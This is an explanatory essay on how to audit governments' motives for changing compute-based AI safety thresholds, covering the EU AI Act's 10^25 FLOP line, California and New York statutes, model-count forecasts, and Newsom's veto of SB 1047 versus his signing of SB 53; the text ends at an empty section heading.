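# Auditing the motives behind changes to AI safety thresholds

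## What AI safety thresholds are, who can change them, and what counts as a motive

Laws on advanced AI use thresholds to reserve their heaviest duties for a small group of models and companies. A threshold is a number in a law or rule above which a model or developer takes on extra duties. Most thresholds are amounts of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The main threshold in the European Union's AI Act is 10^25 FLOP. California and New York set theirs at 10^26 operations, with a second threshold of $500 million in annual revenue.

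Governments can change the numbers that serve as AI safety thresholds. Raising a threshold frees some developers from duties and saves them money. Lowering it brings in more developers, which can help a big company by giving its smaller rivals compliance work that it already does. The government usually publishes a justification for the change, but when that justification concerns safety or model capabilities, people outside government may doubt it because some companies stand to gain. To test that doubt, an auditor first needs to establish what the threshold was, what it was for, and who could change it, and then define "motive" precisely enough that evidence can count for or against one.

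### Why laws count training compute

Ideally, a law would regulate dangerous models strictly and leave harmless ones alone. Thresholds are the usual compromise, because nobody can measure a model's risk directly and a company has to be able to work out whether a law applies to it, preferably before it builds the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It advises policymakers to be clear about the outcome they want and to let that guide their choice of number.

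*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the case for counting operations. It begins with scaling laws, which are observed relationships between the compute used to train a model and the model's error on the kind of data it learns from. Lower error tends to come with more capability. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it, and more people come to rely on it, so more harm can follow if it fails. All of these relationships are correlations, and the later ones are weak.

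Compute also has practical advantages. It can be calculated by simple multiplication. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip for AI training, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week at 312 trillion operations per second. At that theoretical rate, a developer would need about 4,000 such chips for three months to reach 10^25 FLOP, and ten times as many to reach 10^26. Assembling that much hardware takes planning. The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of an EU law, likewise state that training takes considerable planning, including allocating compute up front (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). A developer can therefore estimate before training whether a model will cross the threshold, and can calculate the total before release.

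Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used. A cloud company that rents out the chips, for example, can confirm the amount without learning how the model works. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold does not affect most small companies. Developers also have a reason not to cut compute just to stay under the threshold, since doing so will generally leave them with a weaker model.

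Compute still does not measure risk, and Heim and Koessler do not claim that it does. A compute threshold will include some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability, so models at a fixed threshold become more capable over time. Direct tests of capability would track risk more closely, but they are harder to carry out and cannot be run until there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute as a first filter for deciding which models to examine, and other evidence to decide what a developer must then do.

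People also disagree about which compute to count. After the main training run, developers refine a model with further training and other techniques, which can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The further training usually takes only around 1% of the main run's compute. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, because the scaling laws do not cover it and because other companies often repeat it many times on the same model. EU legislators chose to include it, and the European Commission's online text of *Recital 111* counts both fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. A government could therefore change which models a threshold covers by changing the counting rule, and someone who checked only the threshold's exponent would miss it.

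The link between training compute and capability has weakened since 2024. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points to models that gain ability after training by reasoning for longer, making many attempts at a question, or using software that gives them tools and memory. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in one design may need only 10^24 in another that uses more computing on each answer. The second model would fall below every general compute threshold now in law. Ansari still thinks the thresholds are useful for a first screening, but not as a complete system of control.

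Because compute is an imperfect proxy, there are honest arguments for both raising and lowering a threshold, so an auditor can infer very little about a government's motive from the direction of a change alone. Heim and Koessler give arguments of both kinds. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, since the same capability now takes less compute. Evidence that the models above the threshold pose little risk is a reason to raise it. Another is that smaller companies cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper, because the duties weigh more heavily on them and oversight costs more. This last argument is about cost, which is a legitimate consideration.

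### The numbers and who can move them

The main thresholds stood as follows in October 2026.

| Law | Threshold | Who can change it, and by what act |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | More than 10^25 FLOP: the model is presumed to be a systemic-risk model | The European Commission, by delegated act, if neither Parliament nor Council objects; Parliament and Council, by amending the Act |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 10^26 operations; annual revenue above $500 million for a large frontier developer | The state legislature, by statute |
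| New York RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | The same two numbers as California | The state legislature, by statute; a state office can make rules to implement the law |
| South Korea AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | 10^26 FLOP | The government, by presidential decree |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | More than 10^26 operations | The president, by executive order; the commerce secretary, by redefining the technical conditions |

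The EU AI Act defines a systemic-risk model as a general-purpose model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission can also designate a model individually, whatever its compute, so a full account of who has these duties must include those decisions as well as the compute threshold.

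The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which amends details of an EU law under a power granted by that law. Article 51 ties this power to technical developments, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, that make a change necessary for the threshold to "reflect the state of the art" (ai-act-law.eu). The Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts the act. Either Parliament or the Council can then block the act within three months (*Chapter XI*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time (*Chapter XI*, ai-act-law.eu).

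Article 51 does not list competitiveness as a ground for changing the threshold, so a Commission that wanted a higher threshold to help European industry would have to make a technical case for it. This is not evidence that the Commission would act in bad faith, but it means an outsider can learn less from its stated reason than from a technical reason given by a legislature, which was free to give a different one.

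In Recital 111, the EU legislators call 10^25 an "initial threshold" and foresee adjusting it for technological and industrial change. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds equals about 20 months of growth. Whether 10^25 is now too low is disputed. The Act's first substantive revision, the AI Omnibus of July 2026, left the number unchanged. In the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56, and the threshold is in Article 51. Ansari's list of September 2026 still gives 10^25 as in force.

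California and New York set their thresholds by statute. Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations must publish basic information about it on release. If the developer and its affiliates also have combined annual revenue above $500 million, it counts as a large frontier developer. It must then also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of its risk assessments. New York adopted these numbers in March 2026, when an amendment replaced its definitions with California's. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, notes that New York gave broad rulemaking power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, while California gave its agency nothing similar. Cooley's example of how the New York office might use this power is to add reporting or publication requirements, which would be a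 smaller step than rewriting the definitions. California's Department of Technology can only advise. From 2027, it must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definitions.

South Korea's National Assembly left the threshold's value out of its AI act and told the government to set it by decree, so the government can change it without a vote in the Assembly.

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, was the easiest of the five to undo because a later president could revoke it with a signature. It required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations, report how they protected the finished models from theft, and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Both figures were provisional until the commerce secretary issued a definition.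 President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

### What would make safety the motive

The stated reason is the justification that a decision-maker publishes for a change. The actual motive is a consideration without which the decision-maker would not have made the change, whether or not anyone published it. So "the safety reason drove the change" is a counterfactual claim that the threshold would have stayed the same if the safety reason had been absent and everything else had been equal.

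Whether a stated reason was the actual motive is a separate question from whether it was true or good enough. In a hypothetical country, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. In March the technology minister decides to raise it to 10^26 because the country's largest AI company is threatening to move its laboratory abroad. In June government scientists finish testing the models between the two thresholds and find nothing dangerous. In July the minister announces the change and cites the tests. The tests were sound, and a minister who cared only about safety could have raised the threshold because of them, but they played no part in this minister's decision. If the scientists had found something alarming, the minister would have raised the threshold anyway and looked for a different justification.

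That is a pretext, meaning a stated reason that did not influence the decision and hides one that did. A pretext need not contain a false statement, so checking the science could never expose this minister. If the announcement had also mentioned the company's threat, there would have been no pretext, because nothing that influenced the decision would have been hidden. Courts have their own legal tests for pretext.

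Real decisions usually have mixed motives, meaning that several considerations contributed to one decision. If the minister wanted to keep the company but would not have acted without reassuring tests, both considerations are actual motives, because the change needed both.

Suppose instead that the minister took both the tests and the threat seriously and would have raised the threshold for either alone. Removing just one would not have changed the decision, so by the strict counterfactual neither drove it, although both plainly contributed. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined, and it belongs under mixed motives. Showing that a government would have moved the threshold anyway therefore does not show that its safety reason was a pretext, because that reason may still have contributed to the decision.

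The same distinctions apply to tightening a threshold. A government might lower a threshold after a genuine finding that smaller models can help with cyberattacks. It might also have lowered the threshold without that finding, because an established developer wanted its cheaper competitors to bear the same costs.

A minister can decide alone, but a parliament has hundreds of members. Some may vote for a higher threshold because of the tests, others because of the laboratory, and a few because their party told them to. The counterfactual question of whether the measure would have passed without the safety argument is useful here because it applies even when members had different reasons. The legal form of a change also matters to this question because it determines whose agreement was needed. An executive order needs one person's decision, while a delegated act needs the Commission to adopt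 it and two other institutions not to object, and those institutions may have had their own reasons for letting it through.

Many changes raise no such puzzle, because the government gives cost or competitiveness as its reason. Three days after the revocation of Order 14110, for example, Trump signed a further order on AI policy whose title gave the reason, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The EU's Omnibus is another example, although it left the compute threshold alone. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), presents the changes as part of a programme to strengthen competitiveness and lighten regulatory burdens. The law that followed delayed the duties on many high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions, to December 2027 or later. The duties on systemic-risk models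 kept their timetable, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. People can object to either decision on its merits, but neither government justified its decision by claiming that the risk had fallen, so there is no safety justification to audit. The question of motive in this sense arises only when a government says it moved a threshold because of what models can do or how dangerous they are.

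The motive matters for practical reasons as well as for honesty, because observers need to know it to judge whether the change should be reversed if the safety facts change. Suppose that two years after the invented minister's announcement, new tests show that models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP can help an amateur break into a power company's network. If the earlier tests really drove the decision, then by the ministry's own reasoning the old threshold should come back, and sending the ministry the new results might be enough. If the company's threat to leave drove the decision, the new results remove the published justification but not the motive, because the company can still leave. Anyone who wants the old threshold back will then have to argue with the ministry about jobs and investment, or persuade parliament to overrule it.

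## Testing the stated reason against technical data

When a government gives a safety or capability reason for moving a threshold, it makes a claim about technology, much of which outsiders can check. They can estimate how much compute recent models used, count the models above a given threshold, and look up how quickly algorithms are improving. An auditor can use these figures to work out what change the stated reason called for and compare it with the change the government made.

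Suppose a ministry says it changed a threshold because better algorithms have made smaller models dangerous. If that was the reason, it should have lowered the threshold by roughly the same factor as algorithms had improved since the threshold was last set, and soon after evidence of the improvement appeared. If algorithms had improved tenfold and the ministry cut the threshold a thousandfold, it would need to explain the difference. The auditor should calculate the expected threshold before looking at the new one, since anyone who already knows the answer can usually find inputs that lead to it.

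A mismatch between the stated reason and the technical data is more informative than a match. Officials who want a higher threshold for commercial reasons will choose a technical argument that supports one, so their stated reason will fit the data about as well as a sincere one. Sincere officials are less likely to produce a mismatch, although they still can if they make a mistake or take a long time to act.

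The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a good test case for the method. Governments and experts have argued over it since early 2025, and the AI Act limits the grounds for changing it. The Commission has not changed the number so far, so an auditor can still make the predictions before the decision.

### How 10^25 came under pressure

The 10^25 FLOP threshold dates from the last round of negotiations on the AI Act. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relays a Euractiv report from 7 December 2023 about a compromise document that automatically classed models above the threshold as "systemic". Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* reports that a later Commission briefing left journalists unsure which companies this covered. TechCrunch attended the briefing. According to a garbled copy of its article,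 techcom.pages.dev's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, the Commission suggested that the figure was meant to capture the frontier models of the day and claimed that negotiators never discussed whether OpenAI's GPT-4 or Google's Gemini would exceed it.

That copy is poor evidence of anyone's exact words, but the European Commission later described the threshold's purpose in much the same way. Its question-and-answer document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), presents the threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models. It estimates that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros at the time.

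Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when technical developments make this necessary. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty, not just a power. If that reading is right, the Commission needs to justify keeping an outdated threshold as much as changing it.

In a document dated 20 January 2025, the French government called for an updated threshold by 2 August, when the duties on model providers would begin (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). France sent the document as its contribution to an EU package for simplifying business regulation. It also asked for stronger programmes to help European AI start-ups and for EU competition rules on large technology platforms to cover the whole AI supply chain. Bertuzzi and Comte add that France's economy ministry was trying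 to promote start-ups such as Mistral AI, the country's best-known model developer.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that by July 2025 France and Germany were pushing to raise the threshold to ease the regulatory burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his warnings about AI risk, was among the experts who supported revising it. He also wanted developers to have a right of rebuttal, so they could show that a model above the threshold posed no systemic risk. The Act already contains a narrow version of this right. According to Pinsent Masons, a provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no such risk.

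The French and German position is evidence of what those two governments wanted, but the Commission makes the decision and may have its own reasons. It told member states that it would brief them in September 2025, and it preferred to keep the threshold separate from the wider simplification of digital rules. The Commission would want that separation if it regarded the threshold as a technical matter, but also if it hoped to make a commercial decision look technical.

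Bengio agrees that the number needs revising and has no obvious stake in Mistral's compliance costs, but this suggests only that a sincere case for revision exists. In Bertuzzi's report, Bengio does not ask for a higher number, and officials can have a good argument for a change and still make it for another reason.

An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and moved the criteria for systemic risk down the list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to an update. The Commission does not appear to have proposed or adopted a delegated act on the threshold since then. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*,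 Uuk's (2026) summary of the 18 November meeting of the AI Board, where the Commission meets the member states, does not mention the threshold.

### Two sincere reasons, two very different numbers

Someone who cares only about safety could want a compute threshold to cover every model at least as capable as the best models of 2023, however much compute it took to train, or to cover whichever models are near the frontier at any given time. In December 2023 both aims led to about the same threshold, but they no longer do.

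A compute threshold meant to track a fixed level of capability has to fall as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for that capability drops by a factor of three each year, it drops by a factor of 27 over three years, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

A threshold meant to stay near the frontier has to rise with the largest training runs. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much compute developers use, puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the original threshold was about half of GPT-4's training compute. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Keeping the same ratio would put the threshold at about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly 700 times the threshold that the fixed-capability aim produces.

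The inputs are uncertain, so the calculation needs repeating with other plausible values. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), a nearly threefold reduction each year. The comparison with GPT-4 is also open to question, because *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) lists Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, as the largest model of 2023. Compared with Gemini Ultra, the threshold began at a fifth of the largest model's compute.

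| Aim | Assumption | New threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Hold capability at the 2023 level | Compute needed halves every 14 months | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Hold capability at the 2023 level | Compute needed falls threefold a year | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Hold capability at the 2023 level | Compute needed halves every 5 months | 6.8 × 10^22 |
| Stay near the frontier | One tenth of Grok 4 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Stay near the frontier | One fifth of Grok 4, the ratio to Gemini Ultra in 2023 | 10^26 |
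| Stay near the frontier | Half of Grok 4, the ratio to GPT-4 in 2023 | 2.5 × 10^26 |

The two aims give thresholds that differ by a factor of about 30 to 3,700, depending on which rows are compared. Every version of the fixed-capability aim gives a threshold below 10^25, and every version of the frontier aim gives one above it. A higher threshold therefore does not show that officials gave in to industry, nor does a lower one show that they were protecting established developers from smaller rivals.

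The two developments that Article 51 gives as examples also have different implications for the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if capability is what matters. More efficient hardware makes each operation cheaper but doesn't make a model trained with a given amount of compute more capable. It mainly lets developers afford larger runs, which pushes the frontier up. A Commission statement that cited "technological developments" without saying which ones, and for what purpose, would therefore predict almost nothing, and an auditor could not test it.

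Leaving the threshold at 10^25 also changes the rule's effect, and whether that counts as tightening or loosening depends on the aim. As training runs grow, more models cross the threshold and more developers take on duties, so the rule tightens without any official action. Meanwhile, developers become able to build more capable models below the threshold, which loosens the rule for anyone worried about a particular dangerous ability.

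### Which aim the Act supports

Under the Act, a model has high-impact capabilities only if they equal or surpass those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. The standard rises whenever someone builds a better model, so a model that was outstanding in 2023 but is ordinary in 2026 no longer meets it.

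The Commission takes "recorded" to cover the most advanced models "at any given point in time", not just those that existed when the Act was passed. In its questions and answers, it explains that it may update the threshold to keep singling out those models. It also allows that the same level of capability may carry less risk once society has adapted to it.

Recital 111, however, asks for thresholds that strongly predict a model's capabilities and the systemic risk that comes with them. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous after a competitor releases a better one. The Act deals with this problem mainly by letting the European Commission designate models individually. The Commission says some models below the threshold may also pose systemic risks, for example because very many people use them.

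The fixed-capability aim is also hard to reconcile with other EU rules. In July 2025 the Commission set 10^23 FLOP as its guide to which models count as general-purpose, provided they can generate language, images or video. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at that scale, with another 126 possibly above it. A systemic-risk threshold of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP could have applied duties meant for a handful of companies to a large share of these models. At the fastest rate of algorithmic improvement in the table, the systemic-risk threshold would fall below 10^23 FLOP, so the law would presume systemic risk in models that the Commission does not otherwise count as general-purpose.

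Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view on more practical grounds in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. They think compute thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10^25 would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They call lowering the threshold a "last resort" because it would cover many older systems, and they would rather use other regulation to address the spread of dangerous capabilities.

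If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 and said it wanted to keep up with the state of the art, its reason would fit the Act, the data and the advice it had commissioned. It would also be doing what France and Germany asked for on behalf of their companies. Since the Commission would make the same change whether it was sincere or accommodating those governments, the decision would do little to help an auditor identify its motive. A reduction to 10^24 on grounds of algorithmic efficiency would deserve more scrutiny, because the Commission would have to explain why it had abandoned its own account of what the threshold is for.

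### Counting the models above the line

Some arguments for raising a threshold concern how many models exceed it, which outsiders can check fairly directly. Using Epoch AI's database, Kumar and Manning found four models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023. Epoch's count reached 24 by the end of 2024 and about 30 by April 2025, when two models were above 10^26.

To forecast later counts, Kumar and Manning began with the total compute that the world will use for AI. They combined two estimates of its annual growth, 3.4-fold and, from past training runs, 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which produced a median of about 4.1-fold. They assumed that 40% of the total would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes as it was divided from 2017 to 2023, when models in one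 size band received roughly ten times as much compute in total as models a tenth of their size. For each band, they drew models at random until the models had used up the band's share. They ran this procedure 1,000 times to get a range of outcomes.

| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

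The table gives Kumar and Manning's median forecast of the total number of models released by each date, with the 90% range in brackets. When they checked the method against 2020 to 2023, every real count fell inside its range, but they had fitted the method to data that included those years. The 2024 result is a better test because they left that year out of the fitting. The method predicted 23 models above 10^25 and the real number was 24, although they had supplied the size of that year's biggest model.

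These figures are not a count of systemic-risk models under the Act. Some of the models may never go on sale in Europe, and some generate only images or video and may not be general-purpose in the legal sense. The database also leaves out less prominent models, which makes the forecasts too low. Other methods give much wider ranges. Erben and colleagues, for example, project between 25 and 2,007 models for the year to August 2026.

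Even so, the forecasts are good enough to test a stated reason. Suppose the Commission said it wanted to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A threshold of 10^26 would have been slightly too high for the end of 2025, when the median forecast was seven models, and slightly too low a year later. That threshold roughly fits the stated reason, but it would not fit for long. By the end of 2028, it would cover about 81 models, more than the present threshold was likely to cover in 2026. An official who sincerely wanted a short list would need to plan further increases or some form of automatic updating.

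The Commission might also argue that it cannot supervise so many models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the EU's enforcement powers began in August 2026. Under the median forecast of the number of models at the end of that year, the unit would have about two models per person at the present threshold, and two models for every three people at a threshold of 10^26.

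Erben and colleagues treat limited capacity as a proper reason to raise a threshold, and a regulator that spreads its staff too thinly may examine nothing well. But limited capacity is a different reason from a fall in risk, and Article 51 does not list it among the grounds. An auditor should also be wary of it because the EU decides how many people the unit employs, so an institution that wanted lighter rules could keep the unit small and then cite its workload.

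### Where a new line would fall

A better way to detect favouritism is to list the models near the threshold and see which ones a new threshold would exempt. If the new threshold falls just above the largest model of a company that officials want to help, and the published reason does not lead to that number, favouritism becomes a much more likely explanation. In the EU dispute, the obvious company to check is Mistral. Kumar and Manning, citing Epoch AI's data, name it among the relative newcomers training models at the frontier.

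Developers rarely publish their training compute, but outsiders can often put limits on it. Erben and colleagues describe a simple formula that multiplies the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) a model uses at each step by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to adjust the model afterwards. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below a much more detailed calculation.

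If Mistral's largest model used 50 billion parameters for each token, it would cross 10^25 FLOP after about 33 trillion training tokens and 10^26 after about 330 trillion. Developers have trained models on dozens of trillions of tokens, so someone who did not know how much data Mistral used could not tell whether such a model was above the present threshold of 10^25, but could be fairly sure that it was far below 10^26.

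A threshold of 10^26 would therefore free a company in that position with plenty of room to spare, but it would also free Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini Ultra and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Kumar and Manning put at 3.8 × 10^25. This would limit the benefit to a government trying to help Mistral against American competitors, although those competitors would keep their duties for any newer models above 10^26. Officials with quite different motives could also settle on 10^26 because it is a round number that California and New York already use.

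A new threshold of 3 × 10^25 would be much more revealing. In the table of aims, holding capability fixed never gives a threshold above 1.7 × 10^24, and staying near the frontier never gives one below 5 × 10^25. A threshold between the two would need another explanation, and exempting a favoured company would be a plausible one if that company had just trained a model at 2.8 × 10^25. The present threshold of 10^25 lies in the same gap, so if the Commission keeps it, the reason is probably something other than these two aims, such as giving developers a rule they can plan around.

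The test has limited precision. Estimates of a model's training compute based on its hardware and on its size can differ by a factor of two, so an outsider using either cannot reliably say that a threshold is "just above" a model when the gap is smaller than that. Where no models lie between two possible thresholds, both exempt the same companies, so the choice between them is not evidence for or against favouritism. Developers also hold most of the data. Erben and colleagues warn that leading companies could influence a threshold tied to the largest known training run by choosing what to disclose.

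A government could also help a particular company through the rules for counting training compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of a developer combining ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one. Adding up the compute gives 10^26 FLOP, but they recommend counting only the largest component, which gives 10^25. Their rule has practical reasons behind it, and they acknowledge that developers might exploit it. An auditor should check any such rule the same way as the threshold itself, by finding out which existing models it would release and whether the published reason explains that result.

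Timing is another check, and it may be the most useful one in the EU case. The number of models above 10^25 rose sixfold during 2024, so the Commission already had technical grounds to act in early 2025, when France made its request. It may have waited for sound reasons, since its enforcement powers did not begin until August 2026 and developers value stable rules. But the longer it waits, the less the technical data can explain when it acts. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers plan large training runs 3 to 12 months ahead, and developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. If the Commission raised the threshold after a European company decided to build such a model but before the company had to notify it, the technical data would explain the increase but not its timing.

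## Comparing a decision with the same authority's other decisions

Officials who want to hide a motive can pick a stated reason that fits the technical data, but it is harder to make all their other decisions fit that reason too. A government that gives a reason for one decision should usually act on it when it applies again. If the government ignores the reason in a similar case, outsiders can reasonably doubt how much it mattered the first time.

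The invented minister raised a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, citing tests that found nothing dangerous in that range. Suppose that three months later the same minister bars hospitals from using a foreign model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, saying that models of that size are too dangerous. Unless the minister knows something about that particular model, the two decisions cannot both rest on an honest view of the risk.

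An auditor can similarly check whether the remedy in a single decision fits the stated reason. If a ministry suspends a safety rule because its testing laboratory has burned down, the suspension should end soon after the laboratory reopens, and a permanent repeal would need another explanation.

Both comparisons can mislead. Officials learn things and change their minds, and two cases that look alike from outside may differ in a way that mattered to the people deciding. The auditor also chooses which decisions to compare, and will find a contradiction if the record is long enough. Auditors can reduce this risk by writing down what would count as a similar case before looking up what the authority did.

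### One governor and two bills

On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Because the same person made both decisions and explained them in writing, the pair is one of the best comparisons available in AI policy.

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million. It would also have covered versions of those models that another company had spent at least $10 million developing or modifying, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to run safety tests, limit any risks they found (Fortune, 2024), and have a way to switch off the models they controlled (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon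 Valley*, 2024).

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. SB 53 addresses some of his other objections better than others.

| Objection in the 2024 veto message | SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025 |
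|---|---|
| The bill covers only the largest models, and smaller ones may be as dangerous | Uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations |
| It ignores whether a system works in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data | Its duties do not depend on any of these |
| It applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system | Still covers a large model whatever its function, but asks mainly for publication and reporting |
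| It lacks a basis in empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities | Followed an expert report that Newsom had requested |

On the objection about size, SB 53 arguably goes further in the direction Newsom had criticised. It drops training cost as a criterion but reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small company with a dangerous specialised model would escape the law entirely, and one with a very large model would escape most of it. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature concedes that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need further legislation. It also says that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies.

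Newsom may never have much minded the threshold. He may have wanted to stop SB 1047 for some other reason, such as its cost to California's AI companies, and criticised the threshold because that sounded like a concern for safety. If so, he signed SB 53 with the same threshold because the industry could accept that bill. The circumstances make this plausible. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes SB 1047 as the main target of Silicon Valley's lobbyists in 2024. The next year, the AI developer Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and Meta called it a positive step, although several business groups still opposed it.

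The other reading is that a threshold can be too crude for one set of duties and good enough for another. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, justify any material change to it, and report serious incidents to the state. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Imposing these duties on a harmless model wastes some of the developer's time, but the same mistake under SB 1047 would have been a heavier burden. Newsom also had new advice by 2025. The report he had requested called thresholds imperfect but necessary, and *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) described that report as a roadmap for regulating advanced AI.

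Lighter duties do not answer all of his original objection. They make it less harmful to cover too many models, but his main complaint about the threshold was that it covered too few. A transparency law with a threshold of 10^26 misses the same small models as a strict law with that threshold. A defender of Newsom's consistency would have to argue that a modest law gives the public less false security because it promises less, or that SB 53 is a first step which the state can extend. The yearly review of the law's definitions supports the second defence. But neither the signing message nor the press release, the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), explains why the threshold had become acceptable. The press release only calls the law responsive to the report's recommendations.

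The report is also weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, because Newsom chose who would lead it. Fortune noted that Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist he chose, runs an AI start-up and had publicly opposed SB 1047. He could well have picked her because he wanted good advice, since she is one of the best-known researchers in the field, or because he wanted a lighter bill.

Both bills used the 10^26 threshold, so the threshold alone cannot explain why Newsom vetoed one and signed the other. His objection to it was not enough on its own to make him veto the 2025 bill.

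That does not settle whether the threshold was an actual motive in 2024. Newsom might have accepted heavy duties with a threshold that tracked risk well, or light duties with a crude threshold, but not heavy duties with a crude threshold. In that case the threshold was an actual motive for the veto, even though he later accepted the same number. To find out, an auditor would need to know whether he would have signed a bill as strict as SB 1047 that selected models by their measured risk, and no such bill has reached him.

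Evidence of what the governor's staff asked for could partly fill the gap. The objection was probably sincere if they spent the summer of 2024 asking Wiener to change the threshold, but probably not if they asked only for weaker liability and no shutdown duty. If the governor was worried about small dangerous models, he would also have at least asked in 2025 whether SB 53 could cover them.

Newsom's other decisions are weak evidence of his motive. In the veto message he said that over the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks from AI. That fits his stated preference for regulating particular dangers instead of large models in general, but it would also fit a preference for bills that cost the big developers less. His response to the Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definitions would have been the best future test. They are due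 by 1 January 2027, but his final term ends that month, so a different governor will deal with any bill that follows.

Even on the less flattering reading, "pretext" may be too strong a word, because Newsom was open about his concern for the industry. He began the veto message by praising California's AI companies and warned that the bill might curtail innovation. If that concern decided the matter, he overstated the importance of the threshold but still disclosed his real reason. The quality of his argument is a separate question from his motive. The blogger thezvi, for example, argued against regulating how people use AI systems instead of how developers build them, on the grounds that the state would have no way to enforce limits on use.

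### Late standards and a fixed delay

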